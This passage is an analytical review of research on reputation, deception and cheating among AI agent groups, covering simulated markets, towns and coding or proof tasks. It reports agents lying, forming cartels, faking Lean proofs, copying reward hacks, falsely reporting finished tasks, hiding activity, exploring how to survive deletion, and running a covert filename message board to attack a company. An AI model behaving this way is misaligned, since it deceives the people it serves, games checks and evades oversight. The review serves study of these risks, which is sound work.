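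In the simulations, only about 10% of downloads were fake when malicious peers acted independently, even when they made up as much as 70% of the network. Honest mistakes would have made about 5% of downloads bad anyway. But the simulated network always calculated standings correctly. In practice, several peers calculate each standing and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a coordinated group with more than 40% of the network could corrupt the standings.

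EigenTrust also depends on somebody choosing the initial trusted peers well, which brings back some central authority. Newcomers start with a rating of zero, the same as exposed cheats. The network selects a zero-rated peer 10% of the time to give newcomers a chance, which also helps exposed cheats.

### Honest until the large deal

An agent may earn its reputation honestly and then use it to commit a single fraud. Suppose a trader completes 20 orders worth 10 units each and makes a profit of 2 on each. It then receives an order worth 100. Delivering would earn it 20, for a total profit of 60, while taking the payment and disappearing would earn it 100, for a total of 140. Fraud is more profitable unless the trader expects to lose more than 80 units of later profit as a result, equivalent to 40 more small orders.

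The seller's record gives little warning, because it has kept every promise before the fraud. Even afterwards, 20 of its 21 deals look good. Weighting deals by value would lower its score to 67%, but only after the buyer has lost the money. EigenTrust would react even less, because it would change the cheated buyer's negative rating to zero, as if the two had never traded, and leave the 20 satisfied buyers' ratings unchanged.

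An agent that knows it is about to leave has no reason to protect its reputation. Friedman and Resnick's dues don't solve this problem, because players in their model never know when they will leave. Han and colleagues' trust exploiters behave like departing agents, and they did best when stakes were high and games were short.

One defence is to limit the size of a deal to what the trader would lose by cheating. A trader that expects ten more small orders has 20 units of future profit at stake. Cheating on an order gains it 80% of the order's value, so the limit would be 25 units. Honest traders would then also have to turn down the 100-unit order and its profit of 20. Buyers could instead check large orders regardless of the trader's record, but they would then pay for checks on honest traders.

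Another option is to let agents sell their names when they leave, so that a good reputation stays valuable until then. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which such sales preserve the incentive to cooperate. But a name that can be sold is a less reliable guide to its current user, because a cheat could buy a good record.

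## Markets that run on reputation, and the effect of staked guarantees

The phrase "reputation market" can mean that agents start trading with each other, that their reputations affect whom they trade with and on what terms, or that they buy and sell reputation itself.

Friedman and Resnick discuss agents selling their names when they leave, which would be a trade in reputation. A brief search found no simulation in which agents do this. The closest match is an experiment with people, *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini, 2016), in which participants played a prisoner's dilemma and could pay to appear more cooperative than they had been. The overall level of cooperation hardly changed. This is not a market in reputations, because participants paid to improve their own records rather than to buy good records from others.

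### Trade that needs no reputation

There is much better evidence that agents can learn to trade. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes et al., 2022) describes a DeepMind experiment in a grid world called Fruit Market. Half the agents are apple farmers, which can pick apples immediately but have only a 5% chance per step of picking bananas. They get a reward of 8 for eating a banana and 1 for eating an apple. The other half are banana farmers, with the opposite skills and rewards. Any agent can advertise a trade of up to three of each fruit, such as two apples for one banana.

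The agents soon specialised in the fruit they could pick easily and traded it for the fruit they preferred. When both kinds of tree were equally common, they first swapped one for one, then moved to two for two, briefly to three apples for two bananas, and finally to three for three. When apple trees were twice as common, they settled on three apples for two bananas. Every rate the agents could offer was better than eating their own fruit, since even an apple farmer that gave up three apples for one banana would get a reward of 8 instead of 3, so the payoffs alone didn't determine the rate they settled on.

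Exchange rates moved because the program gave priority to generous offers. If everyone is trading two apples for two bananas, an apple farmer that offers three for two goes to the front of the queue, but it gives up only two apples if its partner asked for no more. Agents could therefore try undercutting each other at little risk. They responded less well to changes in demand. Raising the banana farmers' reward for eating apples left the price and output of apples about the same.

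Prices also varied by region. On a map where thick walls separated an apple-rich area from a banana-rich one, agents traded three apples for one banana in the apple-rich area and one apple for three bananas in the banana-rich area. On another map, agents in a middle region could trade across thin walls with both sides. When Johanson and colleagues removed three quarters of the middle region's trees, some of the agents there became merchants. They could buy six apples for two bananas on one side and sell them for nine bananas on the other. The middle region's apple farmers bought 37% of the apples they obtained.

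All this depended on rules the designers built in. When two nearby agents made compatible offers, the program swapped their fruit in a single step, which made theft impossible. Agents that could only drop fruit or hand it over never learned to trade, although Garbus and Pollack's agents did learn to trade by dropping food around their campfire. When the program required offers to match exactly, little or no trade developed in 4 of 14 settings. Without a penalty for going hungry, agents mostly picked the fruit they wanted to eat and had almost nothing left to offer.

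Reputation becomes useful when traders can cheat. An agent in Fruit Market has no use for its partner's record, because the program completes every swap and the fruit is always what it appears to be.

### A market with hidden quality

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin, in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers discover it only after paying. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. In each round, a seller has $18 to make high-quality products at $4 each or low-quality ones at $2, and it can advertise either kind as high quality. The platform fixes the price at $8 for products advertised as high quality and $3 for the rest. A high-quality product is worth $12 to the buyer, and a low-quality one $4.

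Buyers give each purchase a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and everyone can see a seller's totals. New ratings appear only after a delay, so sellers have no record in the earliest rounds and can later cheat for a while before the complaints show.

In one version of the market, sellers can also attach a warrant to a product. A warrant is a deposit that the seller stakes on its claim and loses if the claim proves false. The deposit for a high-quality claim is $8. A buyer that receives something worse can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. The seller's profit on each unit is

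profit = price of the advertised quality − cost of the true quality − any forfeited deposit.

| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly advertised | 8 − 4 = $4 | 12 − 8 = $4 |
| Low quality, honestly advertised | 3 − 2 = $1 | 4 − 3 = $1 |
| Low quality sold as high, no successful challenge | 8 − 2 = $6 | 4 − 8 = −$4 |
| Low quality sold as high, successful challenge | 8 − 2 − 8 = −$2 | 4 − 8 + 8 − 1 = $3 |

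Lei and colleagues ran each version five times. They also repeated both versions with a message in the sellers' chat channel describing financial pressure: a rise in platform fees, price cuts by competitors, or a loan payment of $8,400 due within a week. The table gives averages per run.

| Condition | Trust system | Deceptive sales | All sales | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
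| No pressure | Ratings | 45.8 | 357.0 | $1,234 | $776 |
| No pressure | Ratings and warrants | 14.0 | 461.6 | $1,625 | $1,485 |
| Higher fees | Ratings | 7.4 | 481.2 | $1,506 | $1,432 |
| Higher fees | Ratings and warrants | 0.0 | 446.2 | $1,584 | $1,584 |
| Price war | Ratings | 9.8 | 479.4 | $1,449 | $1,351 |
| Price war | Ratings and warrants | 8.0 | 526.2 | $1,530 | $1,450 |
| Debt | Ratings | 9.6 | 444.0 | $1,543 | $1,447 |
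| Debt | Ratings and warrants | 1.0 | 453.6 | $1,575 | $1,565 |

In the runs without pressure, about 13% of sales were deceptive with ratings alone, compared with 3% with warrants. Buyers gained almost twice as much with warrants. Sellers' total profit was nearly a third higher, but their profit per sale was almost the same ($3.52 against $3.46). They earned more mainly because they made more goods, spending about 92% of their production budgets instead of 64%.

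The experiment provides little evidence about how well ratings work, because bad ratings did not hurt sellers. The platform fixed prices, and buyers had so much money that every product sold in every run. A seller could earn $54 per round by making nine low-quality products and lying about them, compared with $16 from four high-quality products sold honestly. A seller interested only in profit would therefore have lied about every unit from the first round, but GPT-4o was much more honest than that.

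The results also don't show that losing deposits made sellers honest. In the unpressured runs with warrants, sellers made an average of 364.6 honest high-quality sales, 83 honest low-quality sales and 14 deceptive ones. At $4, $1 and $6 each, these add up to $1,625.40, exactly the reported profit. The other runs with warrants add up in the same way, so no forfeited deposits were deducted from the reported profits. Either the deceptive sellers sold without warrants, or buyers didn't challenge them, or the totals leave out forfeits.

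A threat can deter even if no one carries it out, but sellers could still lie without a warrant and earn $6, as Lei and colleagues acknowledge. Sellers may have expected buyers to avoid products without warrants, since the prompt included a warning that some goods might not sell. The prompt in the warrant market also included an explanation of what a false claim could cost, which may have made the model more careful about all its claims. The sellers' written reasoning shifted from repairing their ratings to quality and truthful marketing. Lei and colleagues interpret this as a change in how the agents think, but it could also reflect the different wording of the prompts.

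In the ratings-only market, sellers under financial pressure deceived far less than sellers without it. But the pressured sellers also had a chat channel, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the others had one, so the difference may not be due to pressure. The baseline without pressure is also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports an average of 131.6 deceptive listings per run for the ratings-only market, nearly three times the figure in the table.

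With warrants, deception almost disappeared under higher fees and debt but not in the price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants are weakest when pressure reduces profit margins. However, the messages didn't change any price or cost in the game, so margins stayed the same and sellers were reacting only to the text. The gap between 9.8 and 8.0 deceptive sales is also too small to interpret, given five runs per condition and large differences between runs.

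### Results from newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a brief search found no repeat of the warrant test with a newer model. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, using GPT-5.1 to simulate a market for expert services such as repairs. Four experts compete for four customers, each of whom has a big or a small problem, and only the experts can tell which. A treatment that solves either problem costs the expert 6, while one that solves only small problems costs 2. Customers pay the expert's price and gain 10 if the treatment works, or they can stay out of the market and earn 1.6.

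In one-round markets with no customer protection, experts with no stated goal and experts told to maximise their own payoff both planned to sell everyone the cheap treatment at the high price. No customers came to them. When the rules made experts liable for solving the problem, every customer took part, though experts still overcharged when they could. Like a warrant, this rule guaranteed the outcome of each sale, but the program enforced it by making it impossible to leave a problem unsolved, and experts staked nothing.

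Erlei and Meub also ran markets of 16 rounds without liability, in which customers either could or couldn't recognise experts they had used before. Customers didn't hear about each other's experiences, so this tests direct experience more than reputation. Recognition raised the total income of experts and customers from $234 to $322 when experts had no stated goal. When experts were told to maximise their own payoff, recognition reduced customers' earnings from $160 to $55, below the $102 they would have earned by staying out of the market. Customers kept returning to dishonest experts as long as prices looked low, so a newer model with more information about its partners didn't reliably use it to punish cheats.

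### How human traders respond

People seem to make better use of records. Yamagishi and Matsuda (2003), in *The Role of Reputation in Open and Closed Groups*, had Japanese students trade goods online in a laboratory, where sellers could cheat buyers on quality. Traders kept their identities in the closed market but could return to the open one under a new name with a fresh score. Reputation reduced the problem of poor-quality goods in both. It made the closed market much more efficient overall, but traders with good reputations there gained little for themselves. In the open market, a good reputation brought its owner a substantial financial advantage, as Friedman and Resnick's argument about easily replaced pseudonyms would predict.

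Even a valuable reputation stops restraining a trader that is about to leave the market. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, which found that negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site. When TruthMarketTwin's sellers were asked in every round to imagine that it was the last, all of them said they would switch to low quality. However, *Maintaining vs. milking good reputation when customer feedback is inaccurate* cites research in which sellers with worse reputations were more likely to be forced out of the market. Some of the eBay sellers may therefore have left because of the complaints, rather than cheated because they planned to leave.

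Warrants have also worked with people. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) describes a marketplace with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of sales, and reports that staked claims limited deception by AI agents. Lei and colleagues, who based their market on this design, say that the sellers in the earlier study were language models, the buyers were human, and warrants also raised honest sellers' profits. In the three large studies in *Truth warrants*, social media users shared better-quality news when they could stake money on the truth of what they shared.

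### Why a deposit can work where ratings fail

A bad rating hurts a seller only by reducing its later sales, so it does little to deter a seller that is about to leave, can change its name, or can finish cheating before the rating appears. A seller that stakes a deposit loses it for making a false claim, so a deposit can deter lying even in the final round. The market can also scale the deposit to the size of the deal. The trader with the 100-unit order stood to gain 80 by cheating, so it would do better to deliver if it were certain to lose a deposit of more than 80.

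A warrant also gives buyers information before they pay. Without warrants, buyers who expect false claims should refuse anything advertised as high quality, since it costs $8 and will probably be worth $4. Sellers can then sell only goods honestly advertised as low quality, and each sale creates $2 of combined value for buyer and seller instead of $8. With warrants, buyers can still buy products advertised as high quality but choose only those that carry a warrant. Offering one costs an honest seller nothing if it gets the deposit back, while a dishonest seller expects to lose $8.

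In the inspection game, a listener that checks an honest report wastes its money. Buyers in TruthMarketTwin learn the true quality for free after the sale, so they need to challenge only when they have been cheated. A successful challenge earns them $7 after the fee, so the platform doesn't have to look for lies itself.

It does have to judge challenges correctly. Let d be the chance that a false claim costs a seller its deposit E, and a the chance that a true claim does so because of a wrong judgement. Selling a low-quality product as high quality earns 6 − dE on average, and an honest high-quality sale earns 4 − aE. Honesty pays better when

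(d − a)E > 2.

If judges never penalise true claims and the deposit is $8, a seller earns more by being honest when more than a quarter of lies lose it the deposit. Lei and colleagues derive this threshold for a single product, but a seller can make nine low-quality products on the budget for four high-quality ones, so the threshold over a whole round is slightly more than half. A larger deposit can compensate for missed lies, but no deposit helps if the judge can't tell true claims from false ones. Errors can also make it profitable to challenge true claims, because a buyer pays $1 for a chance at $8 and gains on average if more than one in eight of these challenges succeed.

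Deposits can also price out honest sellers. If a seller had to fund the deposit from its $18 budget, each warranted high-quality product would tie up $12. The seller could then earn $7 by making one such product and three low-quality ones, less than the $9 it could earn by honestly selling nine low-quality products.

Warrants therefore move some of the work to buyers, but someone must still hold the money, establish the truth and enforce the forfeit. In TruthMarketTwin, the program does all of this and has access to the true quality of every product. An actual market would need an arbiter that both sides accept, and that arbiter would be partly a central authority even if buyers started every case.

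For some claims, nobody can cheaply establish the truth. A buyer can't tell whether food is organic by eating it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied a market in which the platform sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. Four language models wrote product listings. Even when told to be honest, they invented between 63% and 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure. The platform lowered a seller's reputation by

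c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, r the seller's current reputation and c the basic strength of the penalty. The allowance τ, set at 7.5%, keeps sellers from losing reputation over a normal number of mistaken complaints. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, on the assumption that their customers scrutinise claims less and so complain less often when misled. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, but only 89% without the allowance.

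The penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote, even though it reduced their sales. They became more honest only when a fall in their rating also triggered an instruction to reconsider the possible causes. When this instruction stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. The platform still had to collect the complaints and control the ratings. The simulation also included false complaints only as honest mistakes, whereas a real competitor could file them on purpose.

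## What carries over to distributed AI systems in use

Companies now run groups of language-model agents that write software, answer customers and look for security flaws. The agents share files, hand each other tasks, and sometimes deal with agents that belong to somebody else. A result from a gathering game applies to such a system only if the conditions that produced it also hold there, and designers built many of those conditions into the games.

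### What the designers supplied

The table lists what the agents started with in nine experiments and what they added.

| Study | Messages | Records of conduct | Lying | Means of checking | What the agents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floreano and colleagues (robots) | Blue light with no set meaning | None | No penalty for shining the light anywhere | Driving to the spot | Signals for food or poison, or light far from the food |
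| Blumenkamp and Prorok | Code learned in training | None | Unrewarded, but training traced each message's effect | None | False maps |
| Garbus and Pollack | None | None | No messages to lie in | Seeing what a partner puts down | Trade, taking back unmatched offers, tolerated theft in some runs |
| Song and colleagues (COOPER) | Shared lists of ratings | Blank scale from −1 to 1 | Impossible, since agents pass on their true ratings | None | A meaning for the ratings |
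| Shi (settlement) | One public and one private message per round | Summaries of the last two rounds | Not mentioned, but the prompt asks what to keep private | Travelling to the region | Unsupported reports and planned silence |
| Bhandary and colleagues | Declared attacks | Accurate record of truthfulness, in some runs | Allowed in some prompts | The record | Empty threats and diversions |
| Chen | Endorsements of hidden answers | Own written summary, in some runs | None, but a scripted agent makes mistakes | Paying a coin | Fewer checks on reliable teams |
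| Ren, Fu and colleagues (RepuNet) | Gossip | Scores, with criteria for judging | Prompt calls gossip "constructive" | Rating the gossip's credibility | Clusters of cooperators that avoid defectors |
| Lei and colleagues (TruthMarketTwin) | Advertised quality | Public ratings | Sellers can misdescribe goods | Quality known after purchase, with paid challenges in some runs | Some false advertising, but less than profit alone would favour |

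No group of agents in these experiments came up with a message channel, a way to record conduct and a way to check claims. They gave a meaning to a light or a rating scale, or found a way to gain from a channel they already had. Garbus and Pollack's agents came closest to building an institution, since they traded without messages or a trade command. But there were only four of them and they spent every night around the same fire, so they had little need for records. The experiments therefore support the prediction that some messages will mislead if agents compete and sending messages uses no resources. They give much less support to the idea that agents left to themselves will develop an honest reputation system.

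Outside these games, however, agents have built a communication channel that nobody gave them. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), describes how OpenAI's agents went looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They used filenames in an internal package manager, a store of software components, as a hidden message board, and together they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. PBS reported that investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had sent 70,000 messages in one week and that around 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents set it up again. Leaving out a message channel therefore doesn't guarantee that agents won't communicate.

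### Which way the differences point

In most of the games, an agent gains only from what it gets. Agents in one company usually work for the same owner on the same task, so their incentives are closer to a team reward. In the food patch example, the finder should signal once it values a unit of other agents' food at more than a third of a unit of its own, which it would under a largely shared reward. Games between rivals therefore make deception within such a team look more likely than it is, and are a better guide to agents that bargain for different owners.

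Developers can still create rivalry within a team through training. Anderson warns that if developers reward each agent for its apparent contribution, agents may exaggerate their work or hide it so that others can't take the credit. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents compete in business, Anthropic's Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8. An agent at work may also gain more by fooling an automated grader than by fooling its colleagues. Most gathering games have no such grader, and in that respect they make cheating look less likely than it is.

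The number of agents matters too. The language-model games described so far had at most about 20 agents. If each agent independently has a chance p of cheating, the chance that at least one of n agents cheats is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, that chance is 4% for four agents, 18% for 20 and 92% for 256. Reputations also have to reach more agents in a large group, and cooperation among Song and colleagues' agents fell by more than half when the group grew from 10 to 60. Results from small groups therefore probably understate the risk of cheating in larger groups and overstate how much their agents would cooperate.

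In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao, Du and Leibo (2026) studied larger populations by having language models write strategies as programs, which people can inspect before use. When the models put individual gain first, newer models tended to produce worse results for the group than older ones. In simulations where users chose among the strategies, populations, especially large ones, risked settling into a poor state.

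The effect of longer interaction depends on whether agents keep the same partners and remember them. In Han and colleagues' model, long games favoured trusting cooperators and short ones favoured exploiters. Results from repeated games like these are too optimistic for an agent that deals with a stranger once and then forgets it. For agents that work together for months, short games probably exaggerate cheating, because the end is always close. But short games also leave little time for errors to build up in an agent's memory or spread through shared files.

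Most of the experiments run every agent on the same model with similar prompts, so their results could be too high or too low for another model. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which also matters in use. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of false reports. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.1%. If they are copies that tend to miss the same reports, all three may miss nearly 10%. Testing one agent at a time therefore makes a group of copies look safer than it is. Anderson argues that the monitoring model should come from a different family than the agents.

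In nearly all these games, the program gives each agent one permanent name. Outside the games, agents are easy to copy and can create and share accounts. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tasks, copies of the model used accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub that other agents had created, according to Anderson. Games with fixed names therefore make reputation look more reliable than it would be on an open network. Their results apply better to a company's closed system, where the owner issues every credential. EigenTrust similarly relies on someone choosing the first trusted peers.

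Logs and digital signatures, by contrast, can make deception easier to detect. A signature lets a receiver verify whose key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. A log can show whether an agent really ran a test or moved a file. In the inspection game, the share of lies falls in proportion to the cost of a check, so an automatic lookup at a hundredth of the cost would cut lies from 10% of reports to 0.1%. In the settlement game, a scout has to walk to the river to check a report, which makes lies about logged facts look more common than they need be when an agent can look up the answer. But a signed message can still be false, and a log helps only if it covers the event and somebody looks it up.

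### Two simulated towns

*Emergence World*, a simulated town, is richer than the gathering games and runs for much longer. Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI ran five copies of the town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four copies each used a single model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture. Agents can read live news and move between more than 40 locations. They hold compute credits that they can give away or steal, and they die if they run out of energy or if the others vote to remove them. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, and agents see these bans in the town's constitution, their prompts and their tool descriptions.

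Crimes in the table are completed punches, thefts and arson attacks. The totals for the single-model worlds come from Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. Akkil and colleagues counted deception by having a language model flag suspicious statements, then comparing each one with the credit ledger and other logs.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
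|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, after seven days | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 |

Each row describes one run, which Akkil and colleagues published as representative of its world. They ran each set-up several times and found similar outcomes overall, but they make no statistical claims about which model is better. They also chose each company's cheaper models, so the table is a poor guide to the strongest models.

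The totals also depend on how long each world lasted. The Gemini world had almost four times as many crimes as the Grok world, but both averaged about 46 a day. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) reports the researchers' view that the agents turned to crime because they had plenty of time to develop distinct personalities. That doesn't fit the Grok world, which collapsed within four days, or the worlds' crime counts, which had clearly diverged within the first week.

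The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions, even excluding 11 that were part of experiments the agents had declared. Typically, an agent told several others "0 CC, I will shut down, send me 1" while the ledger showed that it still had credits. The count doesn't show whether anyone sent credits in response. The program could easily prevent such lies by displaying an agent's balance beside each of its requests for credits. The gap between models is smaller than the totals suggest, since the Claude world averaged 1.2 confirmed deceptions a day and the Grok world about one a day before it died out.

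Counting only messages would have greatly overstated corruption, because agents offered corrupt deals much more often than they completed them. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers to pay for harm to a third agent. Across all five worlds, only two vote trades and no bribes went through. In the other cases, the money never arrived, the vote went the other way, or the recipient returned the payment.

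The audit also shows the danger of basing reputations on an automatic lie detector. Of 81 statements that the language model flagged, 50 were confirmed as deceptive from the logs, including the declared experiments. Another 14 weren't deceptive, and 17 could not be settled from the logs. The false alarms included truthful reports of thefts or arson. If the program had lowered an agent's reputation for every flagged statement, it would have punished agents for making these reports.

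Akkil and colleagues' boldest conclusion, drawn from the mixed world, is that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it. Agents that used Grok broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in the Grok world but only 0.4% in the mixed world. This fits the conclusion, but the Grok world's rate covers only the few days before that world collapsed. There is very little evidence that other agents made Claude behave worse. The two Claude agents in the mixed world committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, compared with none in the Claude world. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) describes Claude agents as honest among themselves and different in the mixed world. For deception, the audit suggests otherwise, because none of the 12 confirmed cases in the mixed world involved a Claude agent.

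In September 2026 the company announced Emergence World 2, which tests how agents react to shocks such as phishing attacks and false information. It lasted 16 days and used seven identical worlds run by different models. According to 杨's article *AI模拟实验现失控行为* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, agents in one scenario accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Agents also developed a language that human observers found hard to follow, tried to hide their activities, and explored how to survive deletion when they thought people might end the experiment.

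The unchecked vote is the most relevant result here, because a check is worth the effort before an irreversible decision. But the news report gives neither results by model nor the number of runs, so the vote shows only that such a failure is possible. The researchers also planned the shocks, so the result can't show how often agents would start a false rumour themselves.

### Agents with real tools

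In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested agents on real software rather than in a game. For two weeks in February 2026, they gave six agents email accounts, chat, file storage and control of a computer. Four agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper describes 11 cases, including some in which agents obeyed strangers, leaked sensitive information, spread unsafe practices to other agents and passed on libellous claims.

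In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret from its owner and then delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher pressed the point and approved the step twice, Ash reset its owner's local email setup and lost access to its mail, without reliably verifying that the secret was gone. In several other cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. These cases resemble the unsupported reports of Shi's scouts more than planned lies, and they show that even an easy check gives no protection unless someone carries it out.

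Shapira and colleagues looked for weaknesses and didn't estimate how often they occur. They also ignored the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, which warns against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely scheduled work for themselves even when told to act autonomously.

AI Digest, a non-profit, has observed agents for much longer in its AI Village, which had been running for 435 days by June 2026, according to Shaastra. The village's 15 agents each have a computer and a file of memories, and they work together in a group chat. They mostly cooperate, but researchers have also seen frustration and deception. When one agent struggled with a video game the group had built, another put itself in charge and demanded progress reports every 30 seconds. Adam Binksmith, a co-founder of AI Digest,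 compares the project to an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study. The project is useful for finding behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but it has no control group, so researchers can't tell what caused the behaviour.

Researchers at DeepMind gave 100 agents mathematical theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. After 37 honest solutions, one agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make the statement trivially true. A shared library automatically stored every proof that the checker accepted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how agents that browsed the library for good technique found the fraudulent proofs. The group "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes.

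About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, according to the technology site tbreak. They audited the fake proofs, warned others, filed complaints and proposed stricter checks. As far as the coverage shows, nobody assigned them these jobs, so this is better evidence of spontaneous checking than most of the gathering games provide. But the whistleblowers had no way to remove a proof or stop a cheat, and the exploit kept spreading. Detecting a false claim is of limited use to a group whose agents can't act on it.

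### When agents see a cheat accepted

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 controlled experiments on this kind of spread, using six commercial models. Agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or write "ABORT" and report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer, although the instructions forbade this. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

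Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats were in the record. A single one raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

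The 44% is surprisingly high for agents that had seen no cheat. Vaid traced such early cheating to one sentence in the instructions explaining that the program accepts code if it passes the visible tests. When the record was empty, 30 of 68 agents cheated with this sentence in their instructions and 4 of 68 without it. A harmless-looking explanation of the rules was enough to start the cheating, though the accepted cheat still had a large effect beyond that of the sentence.

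To test whether rejection discourages copying, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Agents copied it in 96% of cases when the record marked it as accepted, and in 68% when the record also included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission and that the record also supplies a method that works, so a "rejected" label removes the permission but leaves the method visible.

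In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the workers that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. So a reviewer can reject nearly every cheat without stopping agents from trying. The experiment can't show how much of this cheating was copying, because it had no group that saw an empty record. The 34% rate is far above the 6% of agents that cheated without the acceptance sentence or any example to copy, but almost the same as the 33% that cheated in the first round of the team experiment, before they could see any teammate's work.

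In local rejection, a reviewer refuses a bad submission but leaves it where others can see it. A rejected cheat in a shared record can therefore still teach others how to cheat, whereas a lie in the inspection game has no further effect once a listener has caught it. Removing the rejected submission might work better, but Vaid has not tested that. Vaid recommends that a program mark code as accepted only after the code passes hidden tests.

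Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent named the faulty test in the team chat and reminded everyone of the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. An honest agent's note in the record made almost no difference, so warnings also have to appear where others will notice them.

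Vaid then planted one cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. How far cheating spreads therefore depends heavily on the task, and the first problem alone would exaggerate the danger.

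Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another 2026 study, by Hu, Ghahremani and others, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A company therefore can't assume that every model from one developer will avoid copying cheats.

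The agents in Vaid's experiments were fooling a test rather than each other, and their teammates could read the code, so the experiments give little evidence about how often agents lie to teammates. They do give strong evidence that a public record of past work, which reputation systems also depend on, can spread bad conduct when a faulty check approves that conduct.

### How far to trust the simulations

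*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to treat such results as warnings. It divides the risks into coordination failure, conflict, and collusion between agents that are supposed to stay independent. Groups of agents may also develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". If so, testing each agent separately will miss them, and a simulation is a relatively safe place to find them.

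Anderson argues that recent incidents have confirmed these warnings. OpenAI's agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue the attack on Hugging Face, much as Vaid's agents cited the fact that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. In another case, a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate copies of Claude, so that no copy saw the whole plan.

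The match is only partial. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for those tests and used models that were less inclined to refuse such tasks. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have reinforced their behaviour more than it caused it. In most gathering games the danger is that agents deceive each other, but in these incidents they cooperated too readily, so a company that had prepared only for lying between agents would not have been prepared for them.

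Critics of the simulations can point to weak validation. Akkil and colleagues concede that their measures of crime and governance are imperfect proxies. James He, who runs a company that simulates human opinion, told Shaastra that language models learn from the internet, where people behave differently than they do in person. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses agents to predict what people will do. It matters less for studying how the agents themselves behave, but even then a simulated workplace may differ from a real one in ways that change the result.

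Unrealistic simulations can also understate the danger. A 2026 study by Papadopoulos and others tested whether harmful ideas spread between agents and found the risk easy to reduce. Anderson suggests this may be because the ideas that would really spread are hard to simulate.

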